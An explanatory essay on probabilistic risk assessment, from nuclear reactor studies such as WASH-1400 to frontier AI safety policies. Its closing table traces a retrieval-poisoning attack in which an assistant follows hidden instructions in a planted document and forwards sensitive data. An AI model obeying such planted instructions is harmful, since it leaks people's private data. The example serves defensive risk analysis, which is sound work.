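# Detailed risk assessments and acceptable-risk criteria for frontier AI development

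## Risk, harm and the decision to proceed

A detailed risk assessment lists the ways a dangerous system could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and identifies the safeguards against it. An acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. Engineers developed both for fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where a single failure can kill many people. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been adopting versions of both in documents called frontier safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, these policies are meant to keep the risks of developing and deploying such models acceptable.

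The central questions are whether a detailed assessment can show that a model is safe enough for development to proceed, and who decides what counts as safe enough. Most of the terms used to discuss these questions predate frontier AI.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual definitions of harm, hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Engineers mostly call it Guide 51. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The guide treats likelihood as depending on exposure to the hazard, an event that triggers the harm, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

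A model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, is a hazard. It harms nobody while the model sits on a disconnected machine. For that ability to lead to a shutdown of a hospital's computers, someone with bad intentions has to reach the model and get useful help from it, the attack has to work, and the hospital has to fail to contain it. Safeguards at any of these steps lower the likelihood of harm but may not change the severity of a successful attack.

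Guide 51 deals with products and machinery, and its definition of harm is slightly narrow for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts the guide's definition of risk but also counts economic damage and societal disruption as harms.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used an ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They wrote the relation as risk = hazard / safeguards. The equation illustrates that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, and it isn't meant for calculation. Knowledge also counts as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't.

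Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most mature safety-critical industries use both concepts to check whether a system meets its acceptance criteria. Decision-makers take on the residual risk, which is harder to estimate than the inherent risk because the estimate depends on how well the safeguards perform. ISO's general standard *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) cautions that a safeguard may not have the effect its designers assumed.

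### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who had worked on nuclear safety, held that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fit in a table with one row for each scenario: a description $s$, a probability $p$ and a measure of damage $x$. The risk is then the whole set of rows:

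$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

If one deletes the probabilities, the remaining pairs of scenario and damage describe the hazard.

A shorter and more common definition, given in TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk*, is probability multiplied by consequences, with a unit such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. As a hypothetical example, a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people both give one expected death a year. Few people would treat the two as the same problem, or spend money on them in the same way. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) make the same objection when engineers reduce the risk of today's systems to one value.

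Kaplan and Garrick instead proposed representing risk as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, so that each point on the curve gives the probability of damage at or above a given severity. The curves for two designs can cross, with one design better at preventing small accidents and the other at preventing large ones, and then neither is simply "riskier".

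The analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, so Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Frequency is how often something happens over many trials, and probability is a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick defined the scale of probability with a lottery. If a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence that the next coupon drawn will be 632 or lower. A person can have the same confidence about a horse race that will happen only once. An analyst can therefore draw a family of curves and be, say, 90% confident that the true frequency of damage lies below a particular one. This also answers the objection that probabilities cannot be used when data are lacking, because they meant probability for exactly that situation.

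Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes the probabilities and consequences of failures, from qualitative assessment, which gives its results as adjectives such as "small". ISO uses "likelihood" broadly enough to cover both. Adjectives are easier to defend than numbers but harder to check, because two readers can agree that a risk is "small" while thinking of figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

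A harder objection concerns the first question. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear plants, pointed out that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover the infinite number of ways things can go wrong. They worried more about accidents nobody had thought of than about those on the list. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a row to the table, labelled "other", with its own probability. There is always at least one piece of evidence about that probability, because any scenario that had already happened would have its own row. They also observed that every alternative, including doing nothing, has unlisted scenarios, so their existence alone is not a reason to reject a project. The reply is logically fair, but how reassuring it is depends on how much experience has accumulated without an unlisted accident.

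### Analysing, evaluating, deciding

ISO 31000 sets out risk management as a sequence of steps. An organisation first defines the scope of the exercise and its criteria, meaning the amount and type of risk it may or may not take. It then carries out a risk assessment, in which it identifies, analyses and evaluates risks. Next, it treats the risks, for example by adding safeguards or giving up the activity. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, repeats the process.

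ISO 31000 covers every kind of organisation and defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", including good effects. Under that definition, a model that sells better than its maker expected is also a risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who looked for places where frontier AI does not fit the stages of risk management, take their structure from ISO 31000 but give priority on content to Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of harm. This leaves benefits out of the risk estimate, to be considered when someone decides how much risk to take.

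People often confuse three activities within this process:

- Analysing risk means estimating it. The product is a statement about the world, for instance that a certain kind of attack has a certain chance of happening within a year, give or take so much.
- Evaluating risk means comparing that estimate with the criterion. The product is a verdict: within the limit, over it, or too uncertain to tell.
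- Deciding means choosing what to do. The options may include going ahead, adding a safeguard, narrowing the use, waiting for better evidence and stopping.

A developer can estimate risk carefully but set an unreasonable limit on how much risk is acceptable. Even if both the estimate and the limit are sound, managers can still ignore a finding that the risk exceeds the limit.

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Someone who calls a model "safe" is therefore making one claim about the likelihood and severity of harm and another about how much risk society will accept. People can accept the risk estimate but disagree that the risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC advises writers of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write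 "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word to mean there is no risk.

Kaplan and Garrick also doubted the idea of acceptable risk itself. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes one only for some benefit. A small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, and a much larger one may be acceptable if the benefit is large enough. On their view, the only sensible procedure is to compare the costs, benefits and risks of each option and choose. This is hard to reconcile with a criterion set in advance, which limits risk whatever the benefit. The best argument for a fixed limit is mainly psychological. Koessler and colleagues expect it to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, which it can do only if it stays fixed. ISO calls for criteria at the start of an assessment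 but lets an organisation amend them along the way, and a company that has just exceeded its own limit has an obvious motive to do so.

Estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable are not entirely separate, either. Troxell and colleagues argue that analysts make value judgements well before anyone compares a number with a limit, when they choose which harms to count, whose harms those are and how far into the future to look. They don't regard this as a reason to give up on probabilities. But it does mean that an assessment's list of scenarios reflects values, as its final verdict does.

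### High-consequence systems

A system is high-consequence when its worst failures are rare but do large or irreversible harm, and there is too little experience with it to estimate their likelihood from past accidents. Motor insurers can estimate next year's crashes from last year's without elaborate scenarios, but nuclear reactor operators have no comparable record of meltdowns.

A clean record is limited evidence about rare disasters. Suppose, again for illustration, that a type of plant has run for 1,000 plant-years without a catastrophe. If the true rate is one in a million per plant-year, the chance of such a record is about 99.9%. At one in 100,000 it is 99%, and at one in 10,000 it is still about 90%. A clean record is therefore likely at all three rates, even though the highest is a hundred times the lowest. So the evidence Kaplan and Garrick could offer about the "other" row is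 real but weak, and it is weaker still for a system that has existed for only a few months.

High-consequence industries estimate risk from the failure rates of components and the judgement of experts, instead of waiting for the whole system to fail often enough to measure its failure rate. These estimates deserve some suspicion. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, that this matters most when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques usually gives more insight than using one alone. Ziosi and colleagues add that historical data are sparse or absent for some frontier AI risks. Developers may have to rely on expert judgement for those risks, and researchers have barely explored how reliable it is.

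Irreversibility makes matters worse, because it takes away the ordinary remedy for a bad estimate, which is to notice the mistake and correct it.

### Frontier AI and its decision points

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI that is at least as capable as the most advanced models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Koessler and colleagues take this definition from the commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. An earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models"; without the word "today's", the frontier moves as models improve. Koessler and colleagues' examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Laws need a more precise threshold, and the European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on computing power. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations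 as posing systemic risk.

It is hard to list what can go wrong with a frontier model, because it has no single purpose and other companies build it into products that its developer may never see. An aircraft is built to fly, so its makers can list the ways it might fail to do so.

Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk from frontier AI could come from a few "go/no-go decisions" inside the companies developing it. A risk assessment can matter at three points.

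The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run. Before training begins, the model doesn't exist, so the assessment is a forecast based on earlier models. Once the run is under way, the company can test the model and still halt training. For example, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

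Staff may then use a new model inside the company for research or programming, long before any customer sees it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often run internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases. Written policies can also be less detailed for internal use. The assessment process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases", in connection with risks from circumventing oversight.

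Public release gets most of the attention, and it can be more or less open. A developer can open access gradually, restrict it to approved users, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the service. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. An assessment therefore has to address a particular form of release, since the same model may be within the risk limit when offered to a hundred vetted customers but far over it when available to everyone.

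At each of these points, someone must already have decided how much risk is enough to stop. ISO 31000 leaves that decision to the organisation, which is reasonable when the organisation's own money is at stake but much less so when strangers would bear the harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have largely written their own criteria. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with explicit limits but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set them. Some in the industry now want government requirements too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. His proposed rules are "capability-based", so they would start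 from what a model can do, and someone would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable.

Troxell and colleagues, drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, argue that calling something a "risk" rather than a danger can favour the industry, because it invites lengthy analysis while the hazard stays in place and leaves critics to prove that the risk is unacceptable. A developer can answer this criticism only if some possible result of its assessment would have stopped the model, and if it did not choose its risk limit after seeing the estimate.

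## How a detailed assessment is built in high-consequence industries

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the likelihood of accidents that are too rare to estimate from past counts, including some that have never happened. Analysts break possible accidents into chains of events, give each step a probability and combine the results. Engineers use PRA in manufacturing, nuclear regulation, spaceflight and defence. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes the practice in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Assessors who deal with hundreds of routine risks often round each probability to the nearest factor of ten. When an accident could kill tens or thousands of people, they do much longer assessments and set out several layers of prevention and mitigation.

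The best-known PRA is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it.

### An accident that had never happened

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know the probability of a reactor disaster long before anyone could calculate it. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the likelihood of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

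Later attempts to do better than a poll failed, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the commission's historian. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with little operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two such accidents a year. A second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless. A few years later, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

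When the AEC approached Rasmussen in March 1972, its technical adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Others at the AEC mainly wanted to reassure the public. Wellock reports that the agency's general manager hoped the study would bury the 1957 figures, and that Commissioner James Ramey quipped that he was against it if it showed a single death.

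American plants of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, but that record was far too short to show how rare meltdowns were. Rasmussen's team therefore had to build its estimate of the risk from the failures of individual parts. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

### From the boundary to the event tree

Analysts start by setting a system boundary, which defines what they will study and what they will leave out. Rasmussen's team covered the water-cooled reactors then in commercial use. It examined Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania in detail, then extended the results to the 100 plants it expected by about 1980. It excluded sabotage from its probability calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was. That is a serious gap for any hazard caused by people who intend harm. This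 step produces a statement of scope and a description of the system detailed enough for an outsider to see how the parts connect.

The next step is to search for hazards. The team located every source of radioactivity in a plant, including the used fuel in storage, and concluded that only melting fuel in the reactor core could release a large amount. This step produces a list of hazards and the reasons for excluding some of them. Those reasons deserve close reading because later steps will not pick up a hazard that analysts drop here.

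The analysts then list starting events, the first things to go wrong, and estimate how often each will happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study sorted them into two main families. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve gives way and cooling water escapes. A "transient" is any condition that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. The reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat. The team also considered outside causes, including earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and aircraft crashes.

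An event tree follows one starting event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, the outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether other systems remove radioactivity from the air inside the building, and whether the building holds. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths. Engineers can cross out about half, because without electricity none of the other systems can run. Each remaining path is called an accident sequence. The resulting document is a set of tree diagrams with a list of their sequences.

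Equipment can fail partially, as when a valve leaks. The team treated doubtful cases as complete failures, which exaggerates the risk, and then re-examined any sequence where this made a difference.

The same method works for an attack. In the following illustrative example, all the numbers are invented. Capable groups attempt an AI-assisted attack that could kill 50 or more people 0.3 times a year, or about three times a decade. Three safeguards stand in the way. The AI model's own safeguard fails with probability 0.1, the developer's checks on accounts fail with probability 0.1, and the target's defences fail with probability 0.05. The event tree has four sequences:

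| What happens after an attempt | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model's safeguard stops it | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The model's safeguard fails, but the account checks stop it | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.027 |
| Both fail, but the target's defences hold | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.00285 |
| All three fail | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00015 |

The four figures add up to 0.3 because every attempt ends in one of these ways. The last row gives the frequency of successful attacks, 1.5 in 10,000 years, which is the product of one frequency and three probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a group that has beaten one safeguard is no more likely than any other group to beat the next. An error of a factor of two in any one of the four numbers makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

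### Fault trees and the numbers that go into them

Analysts usually get a figure such as the 0.1 in the event tree from a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that produce it. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme, and Rasmussen's team at first planned to use them for everything. Fault trees were good at predicting the failure of a single system but bad at handling interactions between safety systems, so the team added event trees. Wellock regards this combination as the study's main innovation.

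The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report uses a loss of power to the safety systems as an example to explain fault trees. These systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either one disables the systems, so the two causes meet at an "or" gate and their probabilities roughly add. If each has a probability of 0.001, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, so these causes meet at an "and" gate, where probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. The analyst continues downward until every branch ends in an event for which data exist, such as a stuck valve or a technician's mistake.

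The figure of 0.1 in the illustrative example is unsupported without a fault tree for the account checks, which might trace their failure to a stolen identity, a careless reviewer or a bug in the screening software.

This step produces a separate report on each safety system. Two competent analysts can draw very different fault trees for the same system and still agree on the probability that it will fail, which makes the trees hard to compare. Each analyst also has to stop tracing causes at some point and assume that the ones left out do not matter.

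The next step is to collect failure data. A few hundred reactor-years were too few to give reliable failure rates for most components, so Rasmussen's team borrowed data from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves work under similar conditions. For components that an accident might expose to hot steam and radiation, specialists judged how much to raise the failure rate and widen its uncertainty. The team also needed rates for operator errors and for equipment out of service during tests and maintenance. All of these numbers go into a data book with their sources and ranges. A separate group checked whether a sample of the components met their design specifications, because the failure rate of a properly built pump is a poor guide to how often a badly built one will fail.

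### Combining, ranking and reviewing

To combine the results, analysts multiply the frequency of the starting event by the failure probabilities along each sequence, allowing for known dependencies, and then add up the frequencies of sequences that lead to similar outcomes. Rasmussen's team grouped sequences by the size and type of the radioactive release, then calculated the consequences for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. This step produces a table of sequences with their probabilities and curves showing the probability of various numbers of deaths.

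Each input has a range as well as a central value. A computer program carried the ranges for component failures up through the fault trees, so that each system's failure probability also had a range. The team reported that its final results were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction for probabilities and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. It argued that PRA can tolerate larger errors than ordinary reliability work, and that a tenfold error in a very small probability often makes little difference. This is reasonable when an estimate is far below any limit that matters, but not when it is close to such a limit.

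The analysts also rank the contributors to risk. They usually begin with crude, pessimistic assumptions, then study the sequences that still look important more carefully. A handful of sequences normally account for most of the risk. Engineers can use the list of these sequences to see where a repair would reduce risk the most, and it is often more useful than the total risk estimate.

Finally, people outside the team review the work. The AEC circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. The responses are in an eleventh appendix to the final report.

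A detailed assessment of a nuclear plant can run to thousands of pages because the plant has so many parts and reviewers need to be able to retrace every number. *Your Book Review* (2023), an Astral Codex Ten essay on Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, quotes his figure of about 20,000 safety components in a plant. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of accident paths and drew fault trees for almost all the major systems in them. Some systems needed several versions of the tree because their chance of failure could depend on which other systems had failed. For example, emergency cooling may be more likely to fail if the water sprays in the reactor building have also failed.

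### The result and the Lewis review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The Atomic Energy Commission had expected a much lower figure. According to Wellock, Rasmussen had won its approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate of one in a million, before doing much of the fault-tree work. Most of the risk turned out to come from small leaks, human error and events that disable several systems at once, rather than from the spectacular accidents early designers had concentrated on, such as the sudden break of a large pipe.

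The predicted consequences were more comforting. The team put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, so only about one meltdown in 150 would be that bad. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from fires, hurricanes and plane crashes, and noted that the reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. Readers could easily trust the reactor figures as much as those for plane crashes, even though plane crashes happen often enough to count and the reactor figures came from a long calculation. The summary did leave the question of acceptable risk to "a broader segment of society".

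Congressman Morris Udall was among those with misgivings, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and that regulators should use them more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of 5, though they couldn't say by how much.

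Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they move into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, the figure is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds:

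$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million, hundreds of times higher than the reported figure of one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Anyone who read only the result could not tell that the bounds were a million times apart.

The reviewers had a much higher opinion of a later estimate that the commission's staff had based on experience. In 659 reactor-years, tests had found a shutdown system out of action once, a rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system is down when needed is therefore about 6 in 100,000, four or five times the study's estimate. Where there are too few data even for this, the reviewers wanted analysts to give bounds instead of a single number.

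The reviewers were less troubled by expert judgement. Experienced handicappers predict horse races well over the long run. Rasmussen's experts had judged only individual steps they knew something about, not the overall chance of a meltdown. The reviewers urged extra caution where nobody had relevant experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's main pressure vessel.

Some of the study's errors understated the risk and others overstated it, and nobody could say which effect was larger. Lewis and colleagues doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had set fire to foam sealant below the control room. Lewis and colleagues also noted that the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as those at Browns Ferry had done.

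Even an assessment thousands of pages long can be impossible to check. The report was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow a single calculation from beginning to end, which had severely hampered outside review.

Lewis explained the verdict on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but said there was no way to measure whether they were. The nuclear industry replied with Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which argued that the study had most likely overestimated the average risk by a factor of 12 but conceded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Others in the industry conceded less. *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cited an industry conclusion that the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly"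 so.

In January 1979, the commission accepted the criticism. Its chairman told Congress that it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still wanted its staff to use PRA more. They could use it to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they were not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any decision. They also had to note how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can confirm. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, had doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show, with high confidence, that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. If he was right, a PRA can help engineers make a plant safer but cannot prove that the plant meets a very strict limit.

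### After Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The accident combined a small leak with human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had ranked among the main sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings.

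The accident restored the method's reputation, but it supported the study's ranking of risks much more than its probability estimates. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in the first 659 reactor-years is about 3%. At one per 4,000, the top of the study's range, the chance is about 15%. One accident is not enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, but it gives no reason to think the study's range was too wide.

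The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then applied the study's insights in its regulations and repeated the assessment on a larger scale. In 1989, it published a draft assessment of five plants to update and extend Rasmussen's work. This time it also requested a peer review of the methods and conclusions, because the results would play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents.

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer notes that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and credits probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Training, equipment and management changed over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from PRA. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is also harder to reconcile with this explanation. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the 14-metre tsunami it caused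 then flooded the backup generators. The plant's owner had considered and rejected higher sea walls.

### What the trees miss: FMEA and STPA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components, whereas a fault tree starts from a failure the analyst has already thought of. The analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The results go in a table with a row for every failure mode. A version called FMECA also ranks the failure modes by how critical they are.

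FMEA can turn up effects that no one would have chosen as the top event of a fault tree. In the illustrative example, the event tree covers only whether the account checks stop an attacker. An analyst going through the ways the checks can fail would also notice that they might wrongly lock out the target's own security staff, who use the model to find weaknesses in their network, and so weaken the target's defences. But FMEA normally covers one failure at a time, so it is poor at finding accidents that require several failures.

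System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding how a system could cause an accident even if every part works as designed. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then asks what could lead a controller to make each mistake. Engineers use the resulting list of unsafe commands and their causes to write safety requirements.

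At Three Mile Island, for example, the emergency cooling pumps worked, but the operators cut them back because they believed the reactor had too much water. An indicator light had misled them by showing only that a valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. A fault tree can include "operator error" as a cause with a probability, but analysts using STPA look for the reason a competent operator would make the error, which engineers can usually fix.

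Neither FMEA nor STPA produces the overall probability that a numerical limit requires. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews both methods alongside fault and event trees, and argues that building scenarios must be combined with estimating their likelihood. Estimates miss part of the risk when the scenarios aren't thorough, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh one risk against another.

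## Adapting the method to frontier AI

PRA suits systems that engineers design part by part, but developers create a frontier AI model by setting up a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Two papers nevertheless present ways to apply PRA to such models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a broad framework for finding and ranking the harms a model could do to society. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) covers a narrower subject in more depth, estimating step by step the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It was written by outside experts and researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

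### What changes when the system is a model

An engineer assessing a power grid can diagram its generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no such list of parts. Researchers can read every number inside it but can rarely say what any of them does. A fault tree for "the model helps an attacker" therefore stops almost at once. When it reaches "the model fails to refuse", analysts have only test results to go on, whereas a nuclear engineer could continue down to valves and pumps with known failure rates.

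That result is also weaker evidence than a pump test. If a pump starts 999 times out of 1,000, an engineer has a fair estimate of its failure rate. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to give it, or the testers may not have found the right approach. Wisakanto and colleagues write that tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do.

A pump has failed if it doesn't pump, but a general-purpose model has no fixed function, so it is not obvious what counts as a failure. For example, a model that writes excellent malicious code for a criminal has, in a sense, done its task well.

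Rasmussen's team could leave sabotage out of its reactor probabilities, but an assessment of AI misuse deals mostly with deliberate harm. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, try again when they fail, and change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A success rate from a few years ago may therefore apply to a kind of attack that criminals have largely stopped using.

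The model's behaviour can also change with a new release or further training, so a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The comparison somewhat overstates how most current models change, since their weights stay fixed until the developer updates them, but the tools, instructions and stored documents around a model can change daily. Assessors also have few serious accidents to count for any version.

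### Searching for hazards by aspect

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they think existing assessments keep returning to the same few well-known dangers. Their remedy is a taxonomy that assessors work through one entry at a time. It has four top-level categories:

- Capabilities are what the model can do, such as planning or writing code.
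- Domain knowledge is what it knows, for example about viruses or software vulnerabilities.
- Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems that could come to harm.

Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be complete, but the lowest contains only examples, so assessors must add hazards that fit the model they are assessing. They can borrow from older catalogues, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of the tactics that hackers use. Its entry on phishing might suggest a hazard in which a model with a good grasp of psychology writes a persuasive message for each victim.

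Assessors examine every aspect in three ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the model while the rest of the system stays fixed. For example, they ask what harm would become possible if the model's planning were that good but its knowledge and access stayed the same. They aim to find levels at which a modest improvement makes a new kind of harm possible.

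Wisakanto and colleagues also look separately for harm from a model's competence and harm from its incompetence, and they expect competence to cause the larger harms. Ordinary testing is good at finding incompetence, such as wrong answers, because testers know what a right answer looks like. Competence and incompetence can also combine. For example, a model that plans well but is bad at foreseeing side effects can skilfully carry out an unsafe plan.

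Finally, assessors consider how aspects interact. Strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network may each be tolerable alone but together allow a sophisticated attack. Assessors can check only pairs systematically because the number of combinations grows so fast. For larger groups, they have to rely on known or imagined threats.

Searching for risks with a taxonomy is more disciplined than brainstorming, but nobody can tell from a completed taxonomy how much it missed. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may anchor assessors on familiar categories, and that no current method fully deals with risks nobody has thought of. Assessors therefore still need Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row to account for scenarios they haven't listed.

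### One pathway from model to harm

For each serious hazard, assessors trace a pathway from the model to the harm. It has six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that looks up stored documents before it answers a question, and an attacker who tampers with those documents:

| Element | In this pathway |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its own store |
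| Hazard at the source | An attacker slips in a document containing hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document |
| Propagation | It retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions |
| Hazard at the end | It forwards sensitive data to someone with no right to see it |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals lose their privacy |

Assessors can build the pathway forward from the source, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. Working in both directions helps them notice gaps. For example, someone who starts from the harm "private data leaks" may think of routes that don't involve stored documents.

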